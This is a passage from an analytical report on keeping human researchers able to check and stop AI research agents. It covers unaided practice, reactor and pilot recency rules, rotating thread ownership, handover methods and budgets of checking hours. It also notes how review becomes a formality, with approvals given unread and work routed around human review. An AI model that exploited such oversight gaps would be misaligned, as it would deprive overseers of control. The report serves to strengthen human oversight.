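Here q is the fraction of skill that people keep each period, and L is the number of periods before new training counts. If people keep 90% of their skill each month and training takes four months to count, then q = 0.9 and L = 4. Someone who starts with exactly the required amount has 90% of it a month later, then 81%, then 73%. To meet the requirement in the fourth month, they have to start with 1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372 times the required amount.

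At the model's 5% false-alarm rate, detecting half of all errors requires a skill of 2.46 in the model's units. A team that needs to detect half in the fourth month should therefore have a skill of 3.37 now (2.46 multiplied by 1.372), which corresponds to detecting about 60% of errors.

The team needs less scheduled practice if help arrives sooner, or if checking by hand during the interruption keeps people in practice, which it probably would to some extent. It needs more if skills fade faster. No one has measured q for research skills, but the team can estimate it by retesting people after intervals with different amounts of practice. The team can estimate L from how long new colleagues take to become competent.

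### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

The law requires recent practice in both nuclear power and aviation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses* requires operators at US nuclear power plants to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short, even one who still remembers everything, must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant, before returning.

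Operators also have to pass a practical operating test every year and a written examination, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects every two years. Unless the NRC has approved another training plan, operators must practise a list of rare events, on a simulator if necessary. The list includes loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, which they practise every year, and a malfunction of an automatic control system, which they practise every two years. The malfunction exercise is the closest equivalent to a researcher working without agents, whereas the shifts are ordinary work in a partly automated plant.

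The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings within the preceding 90 days, either in the type of aircraft they will fly or in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the minimum must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The check pilot can require further manoeuvres and must certify that the pilot is proficient before the pilot can return.

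Three takeoffs and landings provide little practice in flying without automation. In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, published *Manual Flight Operations* in response to a rise in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low, and to include manual flying in training. It warned that continuous use of automated systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly, but airlines didn't have to follow the advice.

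Three years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that nobody knew whether the advice had worked, because the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew manually. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide data to support the figure. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One of these allowed it in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

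The auditors also describe a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots. Most (80%) said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but the pilots' average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, depending on the manoeuvre, on a scale where the FAA's standard was 4. One pilot who conducted official evaluations told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid mistakes. A research team should likewise expect that people who report regular practice may still score below standard, and that people will use AI tools during a test if they are available.

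Werfelman (2017) reports that the FAA repeated its encouragement in 2017. In October 2020, more than seven years after the original advice, the FAA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* announced plans to survey airlines about how they had responded.

A fixed minimum is easy to enforce and record, but regulators disagree about its value. Later guidance from the FAA (2022) advised airlines against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. A separate set of reactor rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, lets the company that runs the plant design its own program for keeping operators proficient, subject to NRC approval, instead of requiring a fixed number of shifts. Operators still have to take an examination at least every two years, and anyone who fails is off duty until they retrain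 and pass a retake.

Researchers know even less than airlines about how many hours of practice without AI they need, so a team shouldn't treat any number as a safe minimum. It could start with a modest weekly amount to make sure practice happens, record what people do, and adjust the amount based on test results.

### Alternatives to keeping people in practice

A second automated checker may cost less than human practice. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, the second catches nothing new. Two models may share training data, and even a person and a model can miss the same fault if they rely on the same incorrect reference. The team should therefore run both checkers on the same seeded errors and count how many get past both.

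Suspending work needs no practice, and it is a reasonable response for most research findings. Delaying the filter finding by two weeks loses little except time. But people still have to judge what can safely restart, as OpenAI's staff did in July. An organisation under pressure to release a model may also decide not to wait, so the team should agree beforehand which decisions it will postpone.

People can also flag more findings as doubtful. In the model with the strongest checker, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection at the start of an interruption from 21.5% to 50.6% without any additional skill, but people then have to investigate more sound work. If 2 of the example team's 20 weekly findings are faulty, people flag about one finding a week at the lower rate and nearly five at the higher rate. If each flagged finding takes six hours to reproduce, the weekly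 workload rises from about 8 to 28 hours. A team could manage this for a few weeks, especially if the agents are producing less because of the interruption.

Beyond a certain point, these alternatives become necessary because very high detection rates require much more human skill. In the model, at a 5% false-alarm rate, raising unaided detection from 50% to 90% takes about 3.4 times as much skill, and raising it to 99% takes 6.3 times as much. Practice is most useful for decisions that can't wait, when no independent checker is available. A researcher who still debugs experiments may also ask better questions at gates while the agents are working normally, a benefit the model doesn't include.

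### What a programme would cost the example team

Suppose each of the ten researchers practises for one hour a week. Over a 13-week quarter, each spends five hours judging 20 test cases, one hour on feedback, and seven hours on longer tasks such as writing a scoring script.

The test cases can come from the team's sampled reproductions. At three a week, the team reproduces 39 findings a quarter. If one in ten is faulty and every reproduction gives the right answer, about 35 are sound and 4 are faulty. The team keeps 20 of the sound ones as clean cases and plants errors in the other 15. The 4 naturally faulty findings bring the total to 39 cases. Each case is judged by five people who worked on neither the thread nor the reproduction.

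If it takes two hours to plant and check each error, preparation adds 30 hours a quarter. The whole programme then takes about 160 hours a quarter, or 12 a week, which is 30% of the time the team sets aside for checking.

The team can reduce the time this practice takes by combining it with reproduction. Each researcher does about four reproductions a quarter, and writing the scoring code for these without AI gives them much of the practice that the longer tasks would have provided. Dropping those tasks reduces the additional time to about seven hours a week, although reproductions will then take somewhat longer.

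The test would give a useful but rough score for the team as a whole. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measure d′ with a standard error of about 0.25 when people catch half of the faults and wrongly flag 5% of the sound cases. The 95% interval for detection at that false-alarm rate then runs from about 31% to 69%. Ten researchers judging 20 cases each would produce 200 judgments, but the real uncertainty is larger because several people judge the same case, and a hard case can mislead them all. The test can distinguish a team that catches half of the faults from one that catches 90%, but it could easily miss the skill lost in one quarter.

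Using 400 clean cases instead of 100 lowers the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the few false alarms. But the 300 additional judgments would take 75 hours at 15 minutes each, so it makes more sense for the team to combine results from several quarters or share cases with other teams.

Individual scores are much less reliable. Testing one person on 200 cases would take 50 hours. With 20 cases, the standard error is roughly 0.8, and that estimate is too low. Someone with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag none of ten clean cases about 60% of the time, and the formula then gives no finite result unless the team adjusts it.

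The team shouldn't suspend anyone's sign-off because of one such result. It could instead give a longer test to anyone who finds two or fewer of ten faults. A person who catches half of all faults on average would score that low about 5% of the time, and another 20 cases would take them five hours. The longer test also shows more clearly which kinds of fault the person misses, although ten faulty cases spread over five kinds provide only two examples of each. A small team should therefore concentrate on two or three kinds at a time, starting with those its automated checkers are worst at finding.

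## Rotating human ownership of research threads

Under rotating ownership, the authority to direct and stop a research thread passes from one person to another on a schedule. If a thread has the same owner throughout, the rest of the team, however skilled, sees only its findings, and the owner gradually stops questioning choices made months ago. Supporters of rotation expect more people to know each thread and new owners to question settled assumptions. Critics expect owners to know their threads less deeply and responsibility to become unclear when a fault has passed through several owners.

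### How ownership changes hands

When a research thread changes owners, the new owner takes over only the authority, and the agents, records and computing budget stay with the thread. The software that allots computing time lists one owner per thread and changes the name at a set hour, so it is always clear who can stop a run.

Suppose each tenure lasts twelve weeks and the next owner joins for the last two. The newcomer should first read the records and raw results alone and write down whatever looks doubtful. The outgoing owner explains the thread only after that, because a persuasive account of why the agents chose a benchmark can keep the newcomer from questioning the choice. The newcomer then explains the thread back, and the outgoing owner corrects mistakes. If the explanation has serious gaps, they postpone the transfer. For four weeks after the transfer, the former owner answers questions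 but has no vote.

Hospitals have a tested format for this. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied I-PASS, a five-part routine that doctors use to hand over patients at the end of a shift. It adapts easily to the filter thread:

| I-PASS element | In the filter thread |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | Needs attention, because the two-point gain disappeared on the larger model |
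| Patient summary | Best of twelve versions gained 2.0 points; five larger runs averaged 0.2 |
| Action list | Decide whether to repeat the small-model test with new seeds |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If the repeat gains less than 0.5 points, drop the filter |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming owner explains all this back, including why the first gain may have been luck |

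The agents' rationales already contain most of the information for the first four rows. The last row is a comprehension check, which works only if the outgoing owner understands the thread well enough to notice mistakes, and they may not. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. If both people rely on the agents' summaries, the handover can seem to go well even though neither knows what the code does. The newcomer should therefore check a few of the outgoing owner's answers against the logs.

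The team also needs a rule for faults discovered later. Whoever signed a finding remains answerable for approving it, and the current owner is answerable for what happens after the fault is found. An owner in the final weeks may still be tempted to leave an awkward decision to a successor. Delaying the transfer by a week is better than handing over a thread before deciding whether to stop it.

### Full rotation and two lighter versions

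| Design | Who changes | Who stays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rotation | The owner | Nobody | At any moment, the owner has been in charge for only six weeks on average |
| Permanent owner, rotating second | A colleague who follows the thread and can stand in | The owner | The second may become a spectator |
| Rotating outside reviewers | The colleague who signs off findings | The owner | Reviewers learn about findings but not how to run the thread |

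The second person on a thread needs real work to do. The team could have them run the thread alone for a week while the owner is on holiday, which would quickly show whether anyone besides the owner can run it.

Rotating the reviewers takes the least effort, because sign-off already requires a colleague from outside the thread and the team only has to vary who it is. Bodkin and colleagues also want their auditors to rotate, so that new people periodically examine each team's work. But a reviewer can be too new to a thread to judge it well. *Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality* examined six releases of two large software systems, Qt and OpenStack, and found that parts of the software with a larger share of reviewers who lacked expertise in them were more likely to have defects after release. This is a correlation, and inexperienced reviewers may have ended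 up with the neglected parts. Still, a team would do well to keep each reviewer on a thread for several findings in a row.

When a thread ends after eight weeks, the team can give the next thread on a similar subject to a different person, since none of these schedules suits a thread that short.

### What full rotation costs and how many people it informs

Suppose the example team has ten threads that each run for a year or more, each owned by one researcher. Two weeks of overlap in every twelve-week tenure add about 17% to the time people spend as owners (2 / 12). If owning a thread takes six hours a week, the overlaps add 120 hours per twelve-week cycle, or 10 hours a week across the team. If each former owner also spends two hours answering questions, the total comes to nearly 12 hours a week, about 30% of the time the team sets aside for checking.

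The researchers can swap threads in pairs, with a new pair starting about every two weeks so that all five swaps fit into one cycle. If all ten changed at once, the whole team would be winding up one thread while learning another. Tenures will vary by a few weeks because everyone needs a different partner for the next swap.

Pairing a permanent owner with a rotating second person doesn't necessarily take less time. If the second person on each thread spends one hour a week on it, the team again spends 10 hours a week.

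How many people end up knowing each thread depends on how long former owners remain informed. Call that time h, in weeks. One owner leaves every twelve weeks, so in the long run a thread has an average of 1 + h/12 informed people, counting the current owner:

| How long a former owner stays informed | Informed people per thread |
|---|---|
| Indefinitely | 10, after about two years |
| 48 weeks | 5 |
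| 24 weeks | 3 |
| 12 weeks | 2 |
| 6 weeks | 1.5 |

If former owners lose their grasp of the thread within six weeks, rotation provides a second informed person only half the time. They can also fall behind without forgetting anything, because at 20 experiments a week per thread, the agents run another 240 in the twelve weeks after an owner leaves. The team can estimate h, how long former owners stay informed, by occasionally asking them to explain one decision from their own tenure and one that came later.

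Shorter tenures produce more former owners but don't solve this problem. Six-week tenures would double the overhead from overlap to 33%. If people still stayed informed for twelve weeks, each thread would have three informed people instead of two. But each person would have had half as long to learn the thread and would probably forget it sooner.

### Taking a task back from the machine

Studies in aviation, software, hospitals and accounting bear on different parts of the argument, though none of them rotated the owners of research threads. In aviation, people monitored an automated task better after briefly doing it themselves. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had participants complete three 30-minute sessions of simulated flight, handling tracking and fuel management by hand while monitoring an automated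 engine task for failures. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had monitored poorly did so. Both arrangements improved monitoring after the automation resumed.

The same people took part throughout the experiment, so it supports returning work to people rather than replacing one person with another. A permanent owner could get the same benefit by occasionally analysing an experiment by hand. In a rotation, the incoming owner could score one experiment without the agents during the overlap. It is unclear whether an improvement seen within half-hour sessions would last through a twelve-week tenure.

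### Ownership and defects in Windows

The best-known evidence against spreading work among many people comes from Microsoft. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011), in *Don’t Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality*, compared failures in components of Windows Vista and Windows 7 with who had worked on them. "Minor" contributors had made only a small share of a component's changes, and "major" contributors a larger one. Wilson (2011), in *Don't Touch My Code!*, reproduces the correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A positive number means that components with more of something also had more failures:

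| Measure | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Number of major contributors | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.40 | −0.14 |
| Top contributor's share of the work | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| Size | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Large components attract more contributors and also have more failures, which explains part of the pattern. After Bird and colleagues accounted for such known factors, components with more minor contributors still had more failures in both versions. (The pattern is weak in the last column partly because many Windows 7 components had no reported failures yet.) *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) had earlier compared Vista with the open-source programs Eclipse and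 Firefox. It also found links between ownership and failures, but their strength varied between projects.

For rotation, the distinction between minor and major contributors is more useful than the warning about the number of contributors. Failures were strongly linked to having many people who each did a little work, but not consistently linked to having several who each did a lot. This favours long tenures, and seconds who do more than attend meetings. But the comparison is loose, because the Windows developers could all change the same component during the same period, while a rotating thread has one owner at a time and agents write most of its code.

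Bird and colleagues recommend that reviewers examine changes from minor contributors more closely, and that those contributors consult an experienced developer before making changes. A new owner's first decisions deserve the same scrutiny and consultation, and the former owner can help with both during the four weeks they remain available.

### Better handovers in hospitals

Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS in the children's wards of nine hospitals and compared the six months before with the six months after. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions (23%), and harm from preventable errors fell from 4.7 to 3.3 (30%). Unpreventable harm barely changed, as one would expect if better handovers caused the improvement. The spoken handover took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

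The study had no comparison group, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. At the two with the highest initial rates, errors fell from 54.0 to 29.8 and from 56.3 to 39.8 per 100 admissions, so a team whose handovers are already careful may gain less. The programme also included workshops, role-play and feedback from senior doctors, and Starmer and colleagues can't tell which parts mattered. The explain-back step plausibly helped, but there is no separate evidence that it did.

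Later studies are more mixed. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 written handovers and found that eight of nine quality measures were still better after 18 months. Readmission and complication rates did not change significantly. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* presents the benefit as clear for doctors in training but leaves open whether it lasts among experienced physicians, whom most research owners more closely resemble.

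Hospitals have to change shifts anyway, so this evidence compares good handovers with poor ones. It supports taking care over a transfer once a team has decided to rotate, but it doesn't show that teams should rotate. A shift handover also covers a patient's next few hours, while an incoming thread owner has to absorb months of decisions.

### Five-year limits for audit partners

Accounting provides the most direct test of whether a newcomer notices what a predecessor missed. Lennox, in *Auditor tenure and rotation*, describes a 2002 US law that requires replacing the partner who leads a company's audit and the partner who reviews it at least every five years. The idea is that a long relationship with the client makes an auditor less critical, and that a successor who didn't approve the earlier procedures can take a fresh look at them.

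Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, studied 3,852 changes of lead partner at six large US audit firms between 2008 and 2014. By most of their measures, audit quality was unrelated to how long the partner had served. But companies announced corrections to past accounts more often in the first two years after a change, which fits the fresh-look theory.

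After a rotation, audit hours jumped in the new partner's first year and then declined. At large clients, incoming partners apparently shadowed their predecessors before taking over, much like the two-week overlap. Gipper and colleagues think this extra effort prevented a drop in quality while the new partner was learning.

Changing several people at once had larger effects. When a new lead partner arrived with a new reviewing partner or senior manager, clients were more likely to correct their accounts, but the audit took more hours. Gipper and colleagues interpret the corrections as a benefit of fresh eyes, but warn that trouble at the client may have prompted both the new team and the corrections. A research team that uses both an owner and a second should probably change them at different times, and replace both at once only if it suspects the thread has gone badly wrong.

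Other studies of partner rotation disagree about its effect on audit quality. Gipper and colleagues list studies of mandatory rotation in which quality rose, fell or stayed the same. CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication, describes two more that found little or no improvement from bringing in a new partner. One of them found some evidence that quality declined under new partners, perhaps because they knew less about the client.

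The audit findings may understate how much a research team could lose by rotating owners. The typical lead partner does only about 4.5% of the work on an audit, so most of the knowledge stays with the staff when the partner leaves. In a thread run by agents, the owner may be the only person who knows the work. Replacing the entire audit firm is a closer parallel. Lennox quotes a 2003 government study that concluded that mandatory firm changes may not be the most efficient way to improve audits, partly because they lose the old firm's knowledge. Audit partners also have five years in the role, and their successors inherit procedures that change slowly.

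The evidence supports a permanent owner with a rotating second more than it supports full rotation. The second adds another informed person while the one who knows the thread best stays. Full rotation makes more sense when an owner has become too attached to a result to judge it, for instance after dismissing two failed reproductions of it.

### Departures nobody planned

Threads also change owners when people change jobs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, from August 2026, reports that Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines Lab within a year. According to Axios, frequent departures can interrupt research that depends on trust and institutional knowledge.

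Suppose one in five researchers leaves each year. A thread that only one person understands then has a 20% chance of losing that person within a year, so a team with ten such threads should expect to lose the only expert on two of them. If three people understand a thread and leave independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.8% (0.2³). The real risk is higher because colleagues sometimes leave together. Someone who joins a competitor may also lose access to the company's systems immediately, which rules out the overlap and the four weeks of questions.

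Bodkin and colleagues would give a team two months to learn a departed colleague's work on an important system, but that figure is their own judgment and nobody has tested it. The limit applies only to people who actively extend the work. If another team only uses the filter in its training runs, it is unclear whether anyone would have to learn how the researchers on the filter thread reached their conclusion.

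Giving a new owner two months to show that they understand a thread is sensible after a sudden resignation but too long for a planned rotation. Two months is nearly three-quarters of a twelve-week tenure, and the agents would run about 170 experiments in that time under someone who had not yet shown that understanding. In a planned rotation, the new owner should complete the explain-back before the transfer. After a sudden departure, the second can take over at once. If there is no second, the agents can continue with small runs, while larger requests and sign-offs wait until the new owner can explain the thread to a colleague.

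## Dividing a limited budget of human hours among the designs

If the example team used all six designs in full, it would need about 66 human hours a week for checking, but it has set aside 40.

| Design | Hours a week | Delay | What it mainly preserves | How it becomes a formality | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales and summaries | 6 | Almost none | Current knowledge | Owners let the agents write the conclusions too | Weak: experiments on reading and note-taking |
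| Decision gates | 8 | About 15 hours per gate | Power to intervene, some error detection | People approve requests unread | Moderate for workflows that include gates, weak for the gates alone |
| Three reproductions | 24 | A few days if sign-off waits for the result | Error detection, some skill | People rerun the agents' code, or stop looking once the numbers match | Moderate: reruns clearly miss faults, but nobody has measured how many faults people expose |
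| Three short comprehension checks | 4 | Under a day, longer after a failure | Current knowledge | Rehearsed answers, lenient colleagues | Moderate for required explanations (one trial with novices), none for audits |
| Unaided practice | 12 | None | Skill, power to intervene without AI | Predictable exercises, or counting hours instead of faults caught | Moderate in medicine and aviation, none among researchers who use agents |
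| Rotating ownership | 12 (10 for a rotating second) | Slower decisions after a transfer | Current knowledge in several people, power to intervene | Newcomers repeat the agents' summaries | Weak and mixed |

All the hours are assumptions. Gates take eight hours if colleagues spend 15 minutes on each of 20 sign-offs and owners spend 30 minutes on each of six larger requests. A reproduction takes eight hours instead of the six assumed before, because it now includes one hour for writing the scoring code without AI and an average of one hour for tracing results that don't match.

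### Two ways to spend 40 hours

Three reproductions use 24 of the 40 hours, leaving 16 for five designs that would take 42 hours. One budget below keeps the reproductions, and the other drops two of them so that people stay skilled and informed.

| Design | Catching errors now | Keeping skill for later |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales and summaries | 6 | 6 |
| Decision gates | 8 | 8 |
| Reproductions | 24 (three a week) | 8 (one a week) |
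| Comprehension checks | 2 (three a fortnight) | None scheduled |
| Unaided practice | None scheduled | 12 |
| Rotating seconds | None | 6 (on six of the ten threads) |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

Suppose one finding in twenty is faulty and reproducing a faulty finding always exposes the fault. In one quarter, the team has an 86% chance of exposing at least one faulty finding under the error budget and a 49% chance under the skill budget. If every reproduction succeeds, the team can rule out, at 95% confidence, fault rates above about 7% under the error budget but only above about 21% under the skill budget.

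The error budget leaves each thread with only one person who knows it. At the turnover assumed earlier (one researcher in five each year), two of the ten threads would lose that person each year. If six of the threads had a second person who knew them, about one thread a year would lose everyone who knows it (4 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.04). Under the error budget, the team also never tests what its members can detect without AI. Each member gets some practice by writing scoring code about four times a quarter, but the team doesn't find out whether that is enough.

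A less obvious weakness of the skill budget is that one reproduction a week yields only 13 verified findings a quarter, instead of 39, for the tests of unaided detection.

It therefore makes sense to start with the error budget. After a quarter, the team has a first estimate of its error rate and a stock of verified cases for the tests. If it has found few faults, it can move hours to practice and seconds. If it has found many, it should keep reproducing findings, because preparing people for next year doesn't help much if current findings are already misleading other teams.

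### Where the designs help or hinder each other

A reproduction with hand-written scoring code also counts as practice, but this saves only about two hours a week. If the reproducer used AI for the scoring code, three reproductions would take 21 hours a week and a separate practice programme would take 12, for a total of 33. Writing the code by hand raises the reproductions to 24 hours and cuts the rest of the programme to about seven, for a total of about 31. The team also gets scoring code that doesn't share a model's mistakes.

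When an incoming owner explains a thread, the explanation also tests whether the person who will answer at its gates understands it. Seconds can provide a similar check under the skill budget. When a new second joins, the owner answers questions about the thread and the second explains it back, so each learns what the other doesn't know. The four threads without a second don't get this check.

In other combinations, one design undermines another. Good summaries save people from reading raw results, but reading them is part of how people learn what normal results look like. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) found signs of a similar loss of learning at a large software company. The study interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590, most of whom used AI to review code, often to help them understand it. Among the 322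 asked how review had changed, 62% said it felt less like an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Half said it was now less useful for learning new ways to code, and 28% disagreed.

Summaries are only one possible cause, since developers also described larger changes, less time to read them, and authors who passed review comments straight to an agent. Developers were almost evenly divided (43% against 38%) on whether review had become less useful for understanding the codebase. Still, a research team can protect some of the reading with little extra time. Someone already spends an hour a week comparing two summaries with the full records, and the team can rotate that job so that everyone regularly reads raw results.

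Full rotation also leaves fewer independent reproducers. A reproducer should not have worked on the thread, but with twelve-week tenures, five of the ten researchers will have owned a given thread after about a year, and all ten after about two. The team would then have to borrow reproducers from another group or use former owners. Pairing a permanent owner with a rotating second causes the same problem if the second becomes deeply involved.

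### How human work limits speed

Suppose people's work takes up a share h of a project's original duration and AI can't shorten it, while AI makes the rest s times as fast. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As s grows, the overall speedup approaches 1/h but never exceeds it, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If human work takes up 10 days of a 100-day project, the project still takes 10 days even when the agents finish their part instantly.

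| Human share of the original time | Rest 20 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 10.3 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |

Halving the human share of a project speeds it up more as agents get faster, which gives a laboratory a growing reason to cut human work. With agents 20 times as fast, halving that share makes the project about 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and with instant agents it doubles the speed.

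The share h is measured in calendar time, not hours of work. If agents wait 15 hours for an owner who then takes half an hour to decide, the decision adds 15.5 hours to the project. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the same law to chip design, points out that overlapping generation with verification can shorten a project even when the total work stays the same. A reproduction can run while the agents continue with other experiments, and practice doesn't delay any of the agents' work. The eight hours at gates may therefore slow research more than the 24 hours of reproduction, and answering requests faster may help more than dropping a design.

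The 1/h limit also assumes that nothing can make up for scarce human work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a more general ceiling on research capacity when computing power is unlimited. Relative to people working alone, it is

(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

where h is now the share of tasks that only people can do. The parameter σ (sigma), between 0 and 1, describes how easily more of one task compensates for less of another. If σ is 0 and h is 10%, the ceiling is 10 times, as before. If σ is 0.5, it is 100 times.

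Agents can substitute for some human checking. If they run 50 seeds instead of five, the reviewer needs less time to decide whether a gain is noise. But more seeds won't show that the benchmark was the wrong one. The ceiling is therefore probably looser than 1/h for some decisions and close to 1/h for others. No one seems to have measured σ for checking research.

### What happened when output outgrew review

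A company can also get around the limit by letting work skip human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

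The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. Total volume grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human-written review comment | 39% | 21% |
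| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers apparently had a fairly fixed amount of close attention to give. Careful review didn't get faster either. The slowest tenth of changes that received human comments took more than about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review.

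The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The lost comments may have prevented few serious faults, or the faults may not show up in this measure, which misses many defects and incidents. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so He and colleagues regard its productivity gain as an upper bound. The company also gets feedback from tests and customers, while a research team may never get such feedback about a false finding.

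Newman and colleagues report a newer survey, from July and August 2026, in which the typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing code. Keeping up had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. 47% said they now fell short more often of the thoroughness they wanted, and 19% said less often.

People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, probably because overloaded reviewers are the ones who turn to it. Most users still thought it had improved the quality (78%) and speed (68%) of their reviews. These are self-reports from one company, and only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers. Respondents found it most helpful when the organisation made time for review and authors checked their own work before submitting it. For a research team, the equivalent is to have software reject findings with missing records before a person sees them.

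### When another human hour improves accuracy

Adding a person to an AI system can make its decisions worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone where people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

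In one experiment in the analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone on one task, but worse than the AI alone on another. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference on average.

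These results are mainly of historical interest, because the experiments predate today's agents and most asked people to choose from a fixed set of answers. In nearly all of them, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task from the start, which is closer to what a research team would do, and the gains in those three were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

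*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a later study with 45 expert scientists, suggests that human reviewers can add something even if they aren't better than AI overall. It compared AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel had criticised, but made only 46% of the panel's specific criticisms. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism far more often (20.9%) than two people did (3.4%), so a second AI reviewer may add less than a person.

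The AI reviewers also made many valid points that people had missed, which is a reason to use both. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey about AI reviews at a 2026 conference, in which 49.4% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. But neither comparison shows that an extra human hour leads to more correct decisions about papers.

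A team can seed errors in its own work and test how well the automated checker alone, people alone, and both together find them. Squared d′ scores add up in Gan and Gan's model, so if the squared score for both together is below the sum of the separate ones, people are noticing the same things as the checker or deferring to it. If they notice the same things, the team should assign them to other kinds of fault. If they defer, it could have them record their verdict before they see the checker's.

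In their model, an hour of human time also adds less as the checker gets stronger. Their figures imply that the intermediate checker alone would catch about 80% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate, and people using it catch 91%. The strongest checker alone would catch 99.1%, and people raise that only to 99.3%.

### Hours that only keep the ability to intervene

For the organisation with the strongest checker, the accuracy figures give almost no reason to spend an hour of human time. But averaged over a long simulation, that organisation misses 41% of errors during interruptions, compared with 23% for the organisation with the weakest checker. An hour spent practising, or learning what another thread's agents are doing, may be valuable in an emergency even if it never changes a finding.

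A team that ranks all its hours by the number of errors they catch will first cut the hours kept for rare interruptions, so it should set these aside as a minimum before dividing the rest. Gan and Gan note that a fixed minimum doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely a rare interruption is, which is seldom clear from an organisation's own history. The team still has to decide how much harm a slow or mistaken intervention could do.

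Time spent approving sound findings from their summaries adds no accuracy and does little to improve the reviewer's ability to intervene. Exercising that ability directly is a better use of the time. Once a quarter, a colleague could give each owner 15 minutes to state, without asking an agent, which jobs are running, who relies on them, and which to stop first. For ten owners, this would take five hours a quarter, counting both people's time.

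### When the volume doubles

Suppose the agents now run 400 experiments and produce 40 findings a week, and people still have 40 hours. Reading summaries takes 11 hours, and gates take 16 if the number of larger requests also doubles. Three reproductions take another 24, which brings the total to 51 hours before any practice or checks of what an owner understands.

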